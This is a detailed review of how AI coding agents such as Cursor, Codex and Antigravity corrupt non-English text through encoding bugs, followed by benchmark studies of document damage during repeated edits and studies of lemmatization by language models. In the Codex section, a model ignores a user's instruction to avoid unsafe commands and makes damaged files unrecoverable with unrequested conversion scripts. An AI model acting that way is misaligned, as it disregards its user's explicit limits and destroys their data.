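### Chinese text in the wrong bytes

The evidence about Cursor's write path is stronger, because staff confirmed the fault and one user ran controls. In *Agent Write/StrReplace tools output GBK-encoded files on Chinese Windows*, a user of Cursor 3.0.13 on Windows 11 reported in April 2026 that the agent saved Chinese text in GBK, an older Chinese encoding, instead of UTF-8. The text looked right in the chat window. A scan of the project found 12 files that earlier agent sessions had converted, none of which the user had edited by hand. The user tried five settings changes, including switching Windows itself to UTF-8, but none made a difference.

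Another user narrowed down the cause in *Agent Write/StrReplace tools encode non-ASCII content as GBK*. The user was running Cursor 3.2.16 on a Mac, with the files on a remote Linux machine, and asked the agent to write 销售单 ("sales order"). The phrase takes nine bytes in UTF-8, starting with E9 94 80, but the file contained six, CF FA CA DB B5 A5, which encode the same characters in GBK. A Python script in the same shell wrote the correct nine bytes, so the operating system and the disk did not cause the error. The user named two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, so the model is probably not the cause either.

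The user then had the agent insert plain ASCII text into a file that already contained non-ASCII characters, and the existing characters stayed intact. The fault appeared only when the agent's new text contained non-ASCII characters, so a tester who made only English edits would have missed it, even in a file full of Chinese.

Cursor's staff have given different explanations for the bug. The better one, from replies in *After the file is written to the workspace, the actual file content* and *Encoding errors on new files*, is that the tool guesses an encoding from the project's existing files, or from the system, and ignores the project's own setting. A reply in *Bug in Cursor 3* instead blames Windows' default encoding, which fits poorly with the Mac report and with the user who changed that default to no effect.

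If so, the damage can spread, because each file the agent saves as GBK makes GBK a more likely guess for the next one. Staff described this as a "majority-detection feedback loop" and suggested starting again in a folder without GBK files. One user complained of hundreds of unreadable files.

The same guess damaged Portuguese text in versions from May to July 2026, and staff confirmed that as well. One user found "sincronização" ("synchronization") in correct UTF-8 in the agent's transcript, but the saved file had "sincroniza??o". The file contained 213 question marks and no accented letters.

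An agent should keep the encoding of any file it edits rather than always save as UTF-8, because some projects depend on other encodings. In *Cursor AI edits corrupt Windows-1252 encoding in C++ projects*, a user describes an old project whose files have to stay in Windows-1252. When the user asked Cursor 2.4.27 for a minimal change, such as removing one line, accented letters throughout the file turned into mojibake, though the editor's status bar still showed the encoding as Windows-1252.

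### Codex and an old Windows shell

Codex often reads and changes files by running shell commands, so it inherits the shell's defaults. In *Incorrect Cyrillic rendering in Codex Agent on Windows*, a user of the Codex extension 0.4.0 on Windows 11 found that Russian comments came out garbled. The agent was running its commands in PowerShell 5.1, which normally assumes the system's older encoding unless a marker in the file names another. The user had also installed PowerShell 7, which defaults to UTF-8, but Codex still started the old version. A second user in the thread saw question marks in place of Polish letters and fixed this by forcing both PowerShell and Python to use UTF-8.

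This fault is hard to assign to one component. Windows supplies the old default and the harness picks the shell, but the model writes the command and could have specified the encoding in it. In *Codex VSCode*, a user with German text told the model not to use the unsafe commands, but it sometimes used them anyway. When asked to repair the damaged files, it made matters worse by writing more conversion scripts without working out what had happened, and some files ended up beyond repair. Another user there said that a written instruction to specify UTF-8 seemed to be working so far.

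OpenAI has fixed parts of this problem in Codex. *Agent IDE*, a public copy of the Codex code with its history, records a November 2025 fix for a bug that replaced Russian shell output with �. A larger change on December 22, *feat(windows) start powershell in utf-8 mode (#7902)*, adds a line to the agent's PowerShell commands that makes the shell print output in UTF-8. OpenAI left this off at first, then turned it on by default on January 16, 2026.

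But the change covers only what PowerShell prints. If PowerShell reads a UTF-8 file with the wrong encoding and turns ü into Ã¼, it will now print Ã¼ as valid UTF-8. One of the tests that came with the change avoids this problem by specifying UTF-8 in the command that reads the file.

That gap may explain a report from July 2026, *Codex on Windows*, in which the Turkish message "Görünen ad zorunludur" ("Display name is required") still reached the agent as "GÃ¶rÃ¼nen ad zorunludur". The error was usually visible, because Codex edits a file by quoting the lines it will change. A garbled quotation doesn't match anything in the file, so the edit fails with a message. The user's workaround is to quote only nearby lines in plain ASCII. The edit then succeeds, but if the model rewrites a Turkish sentence that it has seen only in garbled form, the tool no longer reports an error.

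### Japanese text cut in the middle of a character

In *The replace_file_content tool corrupts the conversation*, manteins reports asking Antigravity 2.1.4 on Windows 11 to replace a table at lines 264 to 275 of a long Japanese file. The editing tool instead wrote the new table around line 101, overwriting an unrelated section. It also split the character 性 (UTF-8 bytes E6 80 A7), leaving a � behind.

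These numbers fit a simple cause, though Google has not confirmed it. The tool may count a position in characters and then apply it in bytes. A Japanese character takes three bytes and an ASCII character takes one, so a mostly Japanese file might average 2.6 bytes per character. If its lines are of similar length, an edit meant for line 264 would land near line

264 / 2.6 ≈ 101

In unaccented English the two counts are equal, so the edit would land in the right place. This agrees with the user's remark that the bug is essentially invisible in English-only work. But this is only one case, and the figure of 2.6 is chosen to match it. The explanation also doesn't account for why the trouble started only after several edits in the same session.

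A search of the user's transcripts found 12 errors that crashed a session and one silent case, in which the tool reported success but the file contained � characters. The errors occurred with three models from two companies, so the tool is a more likely cause than the models. Google's staff could not reproduce the problem and asked for a sample file, which manteins could not share because the text was confidential.

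### Which damage stays silent

The most heavily discussed of these faults on Cursor's forum causes visible errors rather than silent corruption. On Windows, the agent often saved ordinary code as UTF-16, even when the code contained no non-English text. At least one user reported the same problem on a Mac. UTF-16 uses at least two bytes per character, so the word `import` has a zero byte after every letter. In *Spending tokens to repair UTF-16 that should have been UTF-8*, users describe programs that failed on their first line.

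At least one fault seems to come from the model's side. In April 2026, users in *[BUG]Korean characters broken (encoding issue) in Composer/Agent* reported garbled Korean from Composer, Cursor's own model, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked correctly in the same editor. The software that serves the model could also be responsible. If it converts tokens to text one at a time, the fault that Firestone and colleagues traced, it would produce similar output.

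| Product and text | System | Likely origin | How the error shows | Recoverable from the damaged file? | Staff response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, dash in a Russian project | Windows | Harness, read path | Silent | No | Not confirmed |
| Cursor, Chinese saved as GBK | Windows, Mac | Harness, write path | Silent until something opens the file as UTF-8 | Yes | Confirmed |
| Cursor, Portuguese saved with "?" | Windows | Harness, write path | Visible to a reader, no warning | No | Confirmed |
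| Cursor, code saved as UTF-16 | Windows, Mac | Harness, write path | Programs usually fail at once | Yes | Confirmed |
| Cursor, Korean from Composer | Not clear | Model or its server | Visible to a reader | Not known | Acknowledged |
| Codex, Polish letters turned into "?" | Windows | Shell default | Visible to a reader, no warning | No | Partial fix |
| Antigravity, Japanese | Windows | Harness, write path | Crash in 12 of 13 known cases | No | Could not reproduce |

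Whether corruption is noticed depends as much on the type of file as on the type of error. Python raises an error when it reads GBK bytes in a source file that should be UTF-8, so a Chinese comment in code can reveal the fault. The same comment in a text document triggers no error. English-speaking programmers who encounter the UTF-16 bug are more likely to notice it, because compilers check their files many times a day.

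Garbled text may be recoverable until a program reads it in the wrong encoding and saves it. One user in *Agent Write/StrReplace tools corrupt UTF-8 Chinese text on Windows* concluded that the agent had damaged the bytes of a Chinese document, and quoted a line that is mostly � signs. But the line also contains ӱ, a rare Cyrillic letter. In GBK, the adjacent characters 子表 are encoded as D7 D3 B1 ED, and the middle two bytes, D3 B1, are the UTF-8 encoding of ӱ. The file was therefore almost certainly intact GBK, and anyone could have restored the text by opening the file in that encoding. If an agent had read the file as UTF-8 and saved it, most of the Chinese would have been permanently lost.

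### Fixes that did not hold

Cursor's staff promised in early 2026 that version 2.5 would stop the agent from damaging Windows-1252 files, but users of 2.5 reported the same problem. More fixes followed, the latest in March, but in April staff acknowledged that the GBK fault remained. In August, wise_contact reported in *Agent StrReplace/Write saves source files as UTF-16 LE on Windows* that builds broke after almost every edit. Staff called it a known issue and closed the report as a duplicate. As of September, staff had still given no date for a fix in the Portuguese thread.

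Until then, staff recommend having the agent write files through the terminal, with the encoding named in the command. Several users confirm that this produces correct bytes. The workaround doesn't help with the plans that Cursor's agent saves automatically, where the 213 question marks appeared, because the user can't step in before the file is saved.

Some users added scripts that convert files back to UTF-8 after every edit, but these scripts can cause problems too. One user created a single file and found that more than 3,000 others had been re-saved. Staff suspected a repair script from the same thread, which searched the whole project each time it ran. They also advised keeping files under version control and saving versions often, which is safer.

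### Why the reports do not give a rate

Bug reports come only from users who noticed a fault, so they can undercount silent corruption. In the Antigravity figures, crashes were obvious to users, but the one silent case was found only because somebody searched the logs, so the 12 to 1 ratio probably understates the share of silent cases.

Even a careful count of affected files within one project can overstate an agent's errors. In *Spending tokens to repair UTF-16 that should have been UTF-8*, a user posted the log of a cleanup in which an agent converted 43 files from UTF-16. Cursor may not have been responsible for most of them, because 34 were settings for a trading program, in folders where, according to the same log, the program itself writes UTF-16.

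The effect of the text's language is also difficult to separate from the effect of the computer's setup. Staff say in *Why do files generated by Cursor constantly have encoding issues?* that users with Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Turkish system settings can reproduce the write-path bug. Most of the reports come from Windows, which still has a different older encoding for each region. Staff have also confirmed corruption on Linux, in *StrReplace Tool Corrupting UTF-8 Characters*. If Windows is more common among Cursor's users in China than among those in the United States, a comparison of Chinese with English would partly reflect differences between Windows and other systems.

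English text gets corrupted too. The thread about Cursor's command-line agent includes an English description whose emoji turned into question marks. In *Agent `gh pr create --body-file` corrupts Unicode on Windows*, dashes and arrows in an English text became � on the code-sharing site GitHub. The user's own post shows "¡ª" in place of a dash. The GBK bytes for a dash, A1 AA, appear as those two characters in a Western European encoding, so this English text probably came from a computer set up for Chinese.

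The companies could turn such reports into rates with data that their software is well placed to collect. For the write path, the harness could compare the bytes on disk with the text the model sent and log only whether they agree, without storing the text. The useful figure would be

error rate = damaged writes / all writes that contain non-ASCII text

with separate results for each operating system, regional setting, software version and language. Because one bad guess can spread through a project, the companies should count affected projects as well as files. Two hundred GBK files in one folder may all go back to one mistake.

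Corruption on the read path is harder to measure, because the harness would need a record of each file's true encoding. The companies could get a fair estimate by counting the valid UTF-8 files that the harness decoded as something else. To learn how much of the damage went unnoticed, they would also need to record how long each damaged file lasted before someone restored it.

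## Experiments that measure damage to the text itself

Unlike bug reports, an experiment can provide an error rate, because the researchers know how many texts the model received and what each one contained. Two experiments from 2026 compare text before and after a language model has worked on it. Laban and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, put documents through long series of edits. Metzger, in *When Do Agents Help?*, had a model copy passages out of English translations of classical texts. Neither experiment varies the language of the text to be preserved, so they are better evidence of how damage happens than of which languages it affects most.

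### An edit and its reversal

Grading an edited document normally requires someone to prepare the correct result in advance. DELEGATE-52, the benchmark that Laban and colleagues published in April 2026, avoids this by pairing every edit with its reversal. For example, a model splits the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one in date order. If neither step loses anything, the result matches the original ledger.

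If s is the original document and ŝ is the version that comes back, the score is

sim(s, ŝ)

where 1 means that nothing of substance has changed. Laban and colleagues chain ten of these round trips, which makes 20 edits, and each edit starts from whatever the previous one left behind.

The function sim compares the content of documents rather than their bytes. The benchmark covers 52 kinds of document, including Python code, recipes, subtitles and crystallography files, and each kind has its own program that extracts the parts that matter and compares them. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score and the tips 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't lower it at all. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong.

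This scoring suits wrong numbers and missing entries better than damaged characters. A lost accent lowers the score only if the program for that kind of document compares the affected word exactly. The reversal can also hide the damage. If the first edit turns "José Núñez" into "Jose Nunez", a model trained on many Spanish names may restore the accents during the second edit, and the score would be perfect. Laban and colleagues assume that such repairs are rare, which is reasonable for a wrong amount in a ledger but less safe for accents, because the correct spelling is often predictable from the rest of the word. A model would probably make fewer of these repairs in Fon than in Spanish, so a round-trip test could exaggerate the difference between the two languages.

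A model could also get a perfect score by leaving the document unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues used GPT 5.4 to classify 12,409 edits, and it classified 93.8% as fully or partly attempted. About one edit in six was only partial. Partial edits are probably easier to reverse, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

### What is left after 20 edits

All 19 models lost content. The table shows the average score for the three best models and two older ones, and the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

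| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a loss of 10 points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9% | 49.5% | 80% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96% |

The three best models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. Few people would let an agent make 20 edits without looking at the file, so the first column is closer to ordinary use. The best models still lost 3 to 6 points in that column.

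The losses were concentrated in a few bad round trips. For every model, drops of 10 points or more made up at least 80% of the total loss, and many other round trips left the document nearly intact. Someone who spot-checks three of the 20 edits may well see only good ones and conclude that the agent is reliable.

Better models also made errors that are harder to notice. In the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, missing content accounted for 70–73% of the loss. In the two Claude models it accounted for only 22–27%, and the rest came from content that was present but wrong. Counting rows before and after an edit would catch many of the older models' errors but few of the newer ones'. Asking another model to compare the two versions is less reliable than an exact comparison. When GPT 5.4 rated pairs of similar length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the benchmark's scores, and it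 tended to rate damaged documents too highly when they looked like the original.

Python code was the only kind of document on which most models scored 98% or more after 20 edits, and 17 of the 19 models edited it without loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in 11 of the 52 kinds of document. In a separate analysis of GPT 5.2, repetitive and highly structured files were damaged less than ordinary prose. An agent's record on code is therefore a poor guide to how well it will preserve a report or a customer's letter, even in English.

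The results drew enough attention that the researchers published clarifications in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe the benchmark as a stress test and put the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34% over 20 edits, and under 1% for Python. The 19–34% range fits the scores of the five best models in the original paper. The researchers add that they did not measure whether the models completed their tasks or satisfied users, and that commercial products can reduce the damage with verification steps, specialized tools and human oversight.

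These are fair points, especially the one about products with better software around the model. But Microsoft gives no figures for such a product, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Newer models will probably also do better. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, and the two versions are only 16 months apart.

### A baseline, probably in English

Laban and colleagues report no scores by language and do not state which languages their documents are in. They found most of the documents by searching GitHub, and looked for variety in subject, structure, size and style of authorship, but not in language. To measure how closely a text resembles ordinary prose, they assume that about 45% of the words in such prose are function words, such as "the" and "of". That figure fits English far better than Finnish, which often uses case endings instead. The documents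 are presumably mostly in English, with some foreign words, since one example instruction mentions customers who have trouble pronouncing the names of dishes. The 25% loss is a useful baseline, but it can't show whether language makes a difference.

The benchmark's results on document length suggest one reason why GPT 5.4 might do worse in languages other than English. It scored lower on documents with more tokens, and many languages need more tokens than English for the same content. For example, a customer list might take 4,000 tokens in English and 8,000 in Hindi. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 79.0% on documents of 4,000 tokens and 67.4% on documents of 8,000. But the longer documents in that test contained more entries, while the Hindi list would contain the same entries as the English one, split into more tokens. It may well be easier to edit than a list with more entries.

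GPT 5.2 also scored somewhat lower on documents with many different words, which might put morphologically rich languages at a disadvantage. But the effect was not statistically significant, and these documents also tended to be prose, which was harder anyway.

### Copying English out of classical translations

Metzger's experiment measures copying more directly. It uses 452 texts in Pāli, Sanskrit, Mishnaic Hebrew and Tibetan, which editors had divided into short segments and matched with English translations. Metzger joined the English passages of each text into one continuous string and asked a model to match each piece to its segment. The answer had to contain all the English, in order and exactly as supplied. Metzger could therefore distinguish text the model altered from text it copied correctly but put in the wrong place.

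Metzger tested Meta's model Muse Spark 1.3 in three setups. In the first, it answered in a single call without tools. In the second, it worked as an agent that could write and run code, with a validator program that checked the format and the exact wording without access to the correct answer. The third setup added an auditor, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reviewed the agent's answer and could request changes.

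The single call returned valid output for 437 of the 452 texts. The agent did so for all 452, with or without the auditor. Of the 15 invalid outputs, one only had an inconsistent label. The other 14 altered the text:

- Four added quotation marks, two deleted a space between quotation marks, and two replaced straight quotation marks with curly ones.
- Four changed diacritics in Sanskrit names, in an old English translation that contained scanning errors.
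- One dropped a hyphen.
- One left out a 12-word phrase from a list of similar clauses.

Few readers would notice any of these changes. The changed diacritics are the most relevant to other kinds of data, because the same behavior in a customer file would alter the spelling of people's names without anyone having asked for it. The task was to copy the text, so these changes were errors, although some of the new spellings may be better. Metzger describes one of them as a correction, in quotation marks.

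The failures were very uneven across the four collections.

| Source language | Texts | Invalid single-call outputs | Share | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 49 | 6 | 12% | Quotation marks and the spaces between them; the omitted phrase |
| Sanskrit | 74 | 6 | 8% | Diacritics in names; a hyphen; the inconsistent label |
| Pāli | 50 | 2 | 4% | Curly quotation marks |
| Hebrew | 279 | 1 | 0.4% | A quotation mark |

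The model was copying English in both the Tibetan and the Hebrew cases, yet its failure rate for Tibetan was more than thirty times its rate for Hebrew. The departures suggest that most of the difference comes from the English texts, since some have more quotations inside quotations and others have badly scanned names. The source language may also have contributed, because the model had to read it too, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. A study that compared copying in Tibetan with copying in Hebrew could just as easily mistake an effect of punctuation for an effect of language.

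Whether a text survived also depended partly on chance. Metzger ran 40 of the texts three times. The single call gave valid output for 35, 40 and 37 of them, while the agent gave valid output for all 40 each time. Two of the Tibetan texts failed with the single call in the first and third runs but not in the second, so one clean result doesn't show that a text is safe.

The test was also easier than copying from real files because Metzger first normalized all the texts, straightened curly quotation marks and removed some invisible characters. That was sensible for a study of alignment, but it means the experiment can't show how a model treats the two spellings of é.

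Metzger cites two earlier studies that found similar lapses. AlignAR, which studied Arabic and English texts, found that models do not always reproduce their input exactly. It had the model return sentence numbers as well, and relied on those rather than on the model's copy. In PaliBench, a model extracted passages from English translations of Pāli texts, so the copied text was again English. About 95% of the passages matched the original exactly or after minor normalization.

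### Intact text in the wrong place

Text can remain intact and still be attached to the wrong record. In one verse of the *Mahābhārata*, a Sanskrit epic, the speaker recalls riding through the heavens in a chariot. The single call instead paired this verse with a correctly spelled sentence from the previous verse, in which someone thanks a monarch for a service.

To find errors of this kind, Metzger had three language models judge every case where an answer differed from the editors' version. The models considered most differences defensible, because a translation can often be reasonably divided in more than one place. By majority vote, they found defects in 1.44% of segments for the single call, 0.70% for the agent and 0.61% for the agent with the auditor. Most of the defects were minor. For example, one Pāli segment means "she should ask a second time" and the next means "a third time",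 and the single call assigned the whole English sentence to both. These figures therefore mainly reflect mistakes in matching passages rather than damage to the text.

The agent's rate was about half the single call's, a statistically significant difference of 0.75 points (95% interval 0.17 to 1.42). Adding the auditor had no statistically significant effect. The judges agreed only moderately with one another (kappa 0.37), and no human expert checked their verdicts, so the ranking of the three setups is more reliable than the exact rates.

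Longer texts caused much larger errors. Metzger used ten Pāli discourses as their publisher presents them online, with the translator's notes and up to about 6,600 words of English.

| Setup | Segments matching the editors, short texts | Whole discourses | The same discourses in short chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 93.4% | 71.5% | 93.4% |
| Agent | 93.9% | 84.3% | 93.5% |
| Agent with auditor | 93.9% | 92.1% | 93.6% |

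In one discourse, the auditor found that the agent had shifted the English for 63 consecutive segments by one position. The agent's answer had passed the validator because the English was complete, in the right order and correctly spelled. The equivalent in a customer file would be 63 consecutive phone numbers each moved down one row, with the row count still correct and every number real.

The auditor's reviews of the long discourses gained 116 correct segments and lost none. On the short texts, it approved 97% of the agent's answers at the first review, and its changes gained 16 correct segments and lost 13. A long run of shifted passages is probably easy for a reviewer to recognize, even in a language as thinly documented as Pāli, because names and repeated phrases no longer line up. Errors at the ambiguous boundaries in the short texts don't produce such visible mismatches.

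Cutting the discourses into chunks of about 850 words removed nearly all of the difference between the setups. However, Metzger matched the English to each chunk using the editors' alignment, which someone with a real document would not have. The result suggests that working in short pieces helps, but it does not show how well this would work if the agent had to find the pieces itself.

### Why tools helped in one experiment

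Tools made the output worse in DELEGATE-52. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a simple harness that let them read, write and delete files and run Python. On average, the models scored 6 points lower after 20 edits than they did without tools. In Metzger's experiment, the agent with tools never altered the English.

One possible explanation is that Metzger's agent had an exact external check, a validator it was told to run before finishing. The harness in DELEGATE-52 only required the model to write something before it declared the task finished. The validator never caught an error, since every answer from the agent passed at the first attempt, but the instruction to run an exact check may have led the agent to work more carefully. Metzger did not test an agent without the validator, so the experiment can't confirm this.

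The session logs support a different explanation. In 445 of the 452 sessions, the agent wrote code that cut the passages out of the supplied text. The agent only had to decide where each passage began and ended. The code copied the characters, so the agent could not add a quotation mark or skip a clause while copying.

The models in DELEGATE-52 used code much less. Laban and colleagues excluded tasks that a short program could complete, and the models often rewrote whole files themselves.

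| Model | Tasks edited with code alone | Score after 20 edits, without tools | With tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 71.5% | 68.3% | −3.2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 39% | 66.1% | 63.4% | −2.7 |
| GPT 5.1 | 15% | 60.5% | 52.1% | −8.4 |
| GPT 4.1 | 10% | 49.5% | 40.4% | −9.1 |

The two models that relied most on code lost about 3 points with tools, and the other two lost 8 or 9. This fits the explanation, but four models are too few to settle it, and the two that relied most on code were also the more capable.

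The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. On the short texts, Metzger's agent matched the editors' alignment barely more often than the single call (93.9% against 93.4%, a difference that could be due to chance). Tools reliably improved copying but helped much less with deciding where each passage belonged. A DELEGATE-52 score combines both kinds of error, so an improvement in copying could easily go undetected. The two experiments also used different models and harnesses.

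A direct test would run the same agent with and without a validator, and with and without permission to run code. It could use the documents from DELEGATE-52, since many of that benchmark's edits have properties that a program can verify. For example, after a model splits a ledger by type of expense, the new files together should contain the same entries as the old one.

Anyone who wants an agent to leave text unchanged can already have the model choose the passage and a program copy it, which is the lesson from Metzger's logs. If the program is faulty, as Cursor's file tools were, this only moves the risk from the model to the program.

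### The comparison that is missing

To find out whether agents damage text more often in some languages, researchers would need to give them the same documents in several languages and change nothing else. They could use professional translations of one set of customer records, letters and reports. Including Finnish, Russian, Chinese, Xhosa and Fon would help separate the effects of script, morphology and resources. The English documents should come in two versions, one with only unaccented letters and one with curly quotation marks and names like José Núñez. Otherwise researchers might blame language for a problem caused by punctuation, a mistake they could also make by reading Metzger's results carelessly.

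Each task should change one part of a document and leave the rest alone, for instance by putting the dates into one format. A program can then compare everything outside the dates with the original, byte by byte. This needs no answer key. It also doesn't require the model to undo its edit, which could restore a lost accent and mask the error. Repeating the comparison after Unicode normalization would show which differences are only in Unicode spelling. The documents should keep their original mixture of spellings, and some should contain unusual names or deliberate misspellings, to test whether the agent "corrects" them.

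Comparing the text the model sent with the bytes on disk would separate the harness's errors from the model's. Running every task with and without a validator would answer the question the two existing experiments leave open.

The number of documents matters because the errors are rare. Suppose an agent damages 1% of files in English and 3% in another language. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

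(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 764

files in each language. Repeated runs on the same file would not count as separate files, since a text with awkward punctuation may fail again and again.

Metzger's agent used about $2 worth of model time at list prices for all 452 texts, so computing costs would hardly be an obstacle. The translations would cost far more, particularly in languages with few professional translators.

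## Tests of lemmatization and counting by language models

Researchers have tested lemmatization and counting in far more languages than file editing. Most of these tests put the text in the model's prompt and provide no tools, so they measure what the model can do by reading. An agent may do much better if it runs a good lemmatizer or a short counting script, but it has the weaknesses found in these tests when it relies on its own reading.

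### Lemmatization in six European languages

Braga, Milanese and Pasi (2025) directly compare English with other languages in *Investigating Large Language Models' Linguistic Abilities for Text Preprocessing*. They asked five small open models (4 to 9 billion parameters) to lemmatize tweets in six languages and some news stories in English. The score is the share of words for which the model gave the same lemma as spaCy, a widely used language-processing library.

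| Language | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 77.5% | 82.6% |
| Portuguese | 60.0% | 70.4% |
| German | 57.2% | 67.7% |
| French | 53.3% | 65.7% |
| Italian | 51.3% | 63.9% |
| Spanish | 51.0% | 62.3% |

The weakest model in English scored higher than the strongest model in any other language. But spaCy makes mistakes too, and if it makes more of them in Spanish than in English, even a perfect model would score lower in Spanish. Models can be right where spaCy is wrong, as in one of the paper's examples, where a model used the context to tell "leaves" on a tree from "leaves" of absence. The English score also includes edited news, which is probably easier to lemmatize than tweets.

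Braga and colleagues also trained simple programs to classify the tweets' sentiment from their lemmas. In four of the five other languages, the best result with a model's lemmas was slightly better than the result with spaCy's. This comparison favors the models because it sets the best of their ten results against a single spaCy result. Sentiment can also often be recognized even when many lemmas are wrong. Still, the comparison suggests that the models' real error rates are lower than the table implies. The gap between English and the other languages is probably real but smaller than 12 to 20 points.

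### Four historical languages

Those six languages all have plentiful digital text, and their nouns have few forms compared with Finnish. In *Under-resourced studies of under-resourced languages*, Vidal-Gorène, Kindt and Cafiero (2026) chose the harder cases of Ancient Greek, Classical Armenian, Old Georgian and Syriac, using texts from the 4th to the 15th century. They gave several models up to 500 words with their correct lemmas as examples, then tested the models on passages of about 300 words. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best overall.

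| Language | No examples | 5 examples | 500 examples | 500 examples, text from another work | Test words that need splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 89.3% | 89.6% | 93.3% | 94.2% | 1% |
| Armenian | 68.3% | 69.0% | 79.6% | 76.1% | 19% |
| Georgian | 65.6% | 66.0% | 76.0% | 74.2% | 2% |
| Syriac | 23.0% | 49.0% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 48% |

With about 300 words per test, each figure has a margin of error of up to 5 or 6 points. Greek's lead is therefore solid, but Armenian and Georgian are too close to rank. The study has no English comparison. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well score higher.

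The last column of the table helps to separate errors of language from errors of format. Some written words combine several dictionary words, which the model had to list with an @ sign between them. Georgian *chemgan* ("from me"), for example, becomes *me@gan*. Almost half of the Syriac test words need this treatment. Giving GPT-4o five examples more than doubled its score in Syriac but hardly changed it in the other languages. Five examples are too few to teach Syriac vocabulary, so most of that gain probably came from learning the notation.

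A misplaced @ can also misalign the rows of the output table. If the model splits a word across two rows, every later lemma appears beside the wrong word, and the scoring program marks correct lemmas as errors. Vidal-Gorène and colleagues found this problem frequently in Syriac and conclude that the scores understate the models' ability. They recommend a more robust output format, such as JSON. Their conclusion about the models is fair, but a file with shifted rows still contains wrong data, as with the 63 shifted passages in Metzger's experiment.

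In Armenian, the models sometimes replaced the classical spelling with the reformed one that is now standard in Armenia. The name Hovhannes ("John"), for instance, is spelled Յովհաննէս in the classical system and Հովհաննես in the reformed one. A model that makes this substitution has identified the right word, but a search of its output for the classical form will find nothing, and both spellings look normal.

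Format does not explain all of GPT-4o's errors in Georgian. Only 5 of the 300 Georgian test words needed splitting, yet the model got 72 of the 300 wrong even with 500 examples. Most of those errors presumably concern the language itself, but the paper gives no count of each type, and its review of the errors was, by its own description, very limited.

### Corrections that add errors

*Hybrid Neural-LLM Pipeline for Morphological Glossing in Endangered Language Documentation* (Liang, Mawkanuli and Levow, 2026) tests using a language model to correct another program's glosses of Jungar Tuvan, a Turkic language variety spoken in northwestern China. Glossing means labeling each part of a word with its meaning or grammatical function. In *jïlgï-nan*, the first part gets the label "horse" and the second gets "ABL", for a case that often means "from". Labeling the first part is close to lemmatization,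 because it identifies the dictionary word.

The researchers trained a small neural network on 760 sentences that linguists had glossed by hand. They then prompted DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to correct the network's labels, giving it ten similar sentences as examples.

| Part of word | Network alone | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Words and stems | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Grammatical endings | 92.3% | 86.6% |

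The correction was worthwhile overall, since it fixed about four times as many labels as it spoiled. But the spoiled labels were in the category that had been most reliable, which a linguist short of time would be least likely to recheck. (The network's overall accuracy, 47.4%, is lower than both figures in its column. The breakdown must therefore count the parts of words differently from the overall score, and small differences in it deserve little weight.)

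Giving the models a dictionary did not reliably help. In a related test without the neural network, Liang and colleagues added all 1,498 known word parts and their labels to the prompt, and accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points for three of the four models. They suspect that the plain list format was part of the cause and that a better layout might work. Choosing similar examples made far more difference. DeepSeek's model got 11.8% of the labels right with three random example sentences and 50.6% with the three most similar ones. For an agent lemmatizing a less common language, supplying similar, correctly lemmatized sentences is therefore probably a better first step than supplying a glossary.

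### Training data or grammar?

In the Tuvan results, the small network was right 2.9% of the time for words and stems that appeared at most five times in its training sentences, and 86% of the time for those that appeared more than 20 times. The grammar is the same in both groups, so the amount of training data seems to have a large effect on how hard a language is.

Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, compared how data and grammar affect model accuracy across languages. They used a "wug test", in which people or models form the plural of an invented word, so the answer can't come from memory. For example, if one *sottle* appeared in the garden yesterday and another today, there are now two *sottles*. The researchers made up 30 words in each of four languages and tested 160 native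 speakers and six models: ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek, Mistral and BERT. They left BERT, an older model that failed in every language, out of most of the analysis.

| Language | Speakers | Complexity score | Accuracy of native speakers | Rank of the models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 488 million | 0.41 | 95.7% | 1 |
| English | 1.5 billion | 0.29 | 84.8% | 2 |
| Greek | 12 million | 0.49 | 94.8% | 3 |
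| Catalan | 8 million | 0.42 | 90.9% | 4 |

A language's number of speakers, used as a proxy for its unknown amount of training data, predicted the language models' accuracy better than its complexity did (AIC 277.9 against 290.7, where lower means a better fit). A statistical model that combined the two factors and let each change the effect of the other fit best. For two languages with the same number of speakers, that model predicts higher accuracy on the more complex one.

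Four languages are very few for a conclusion of this kind. The most persuasive comparison is between Spanish and Catalan, which have nearly the same complexity score but differ about sixtyfold in speakers, and the models did significantly worse in Catalan. But the test words could also explain this difference, because the invented Spanish words had very regular plurals, while several Catalan ones required a change of spelling, as when *fronja* becomes *fronges*. A few of the English items resembled words with irregular plurals, and some people and models wrote *sungi* as the plural of *sungus*. The choice of test words could account for a good part of the ranking.

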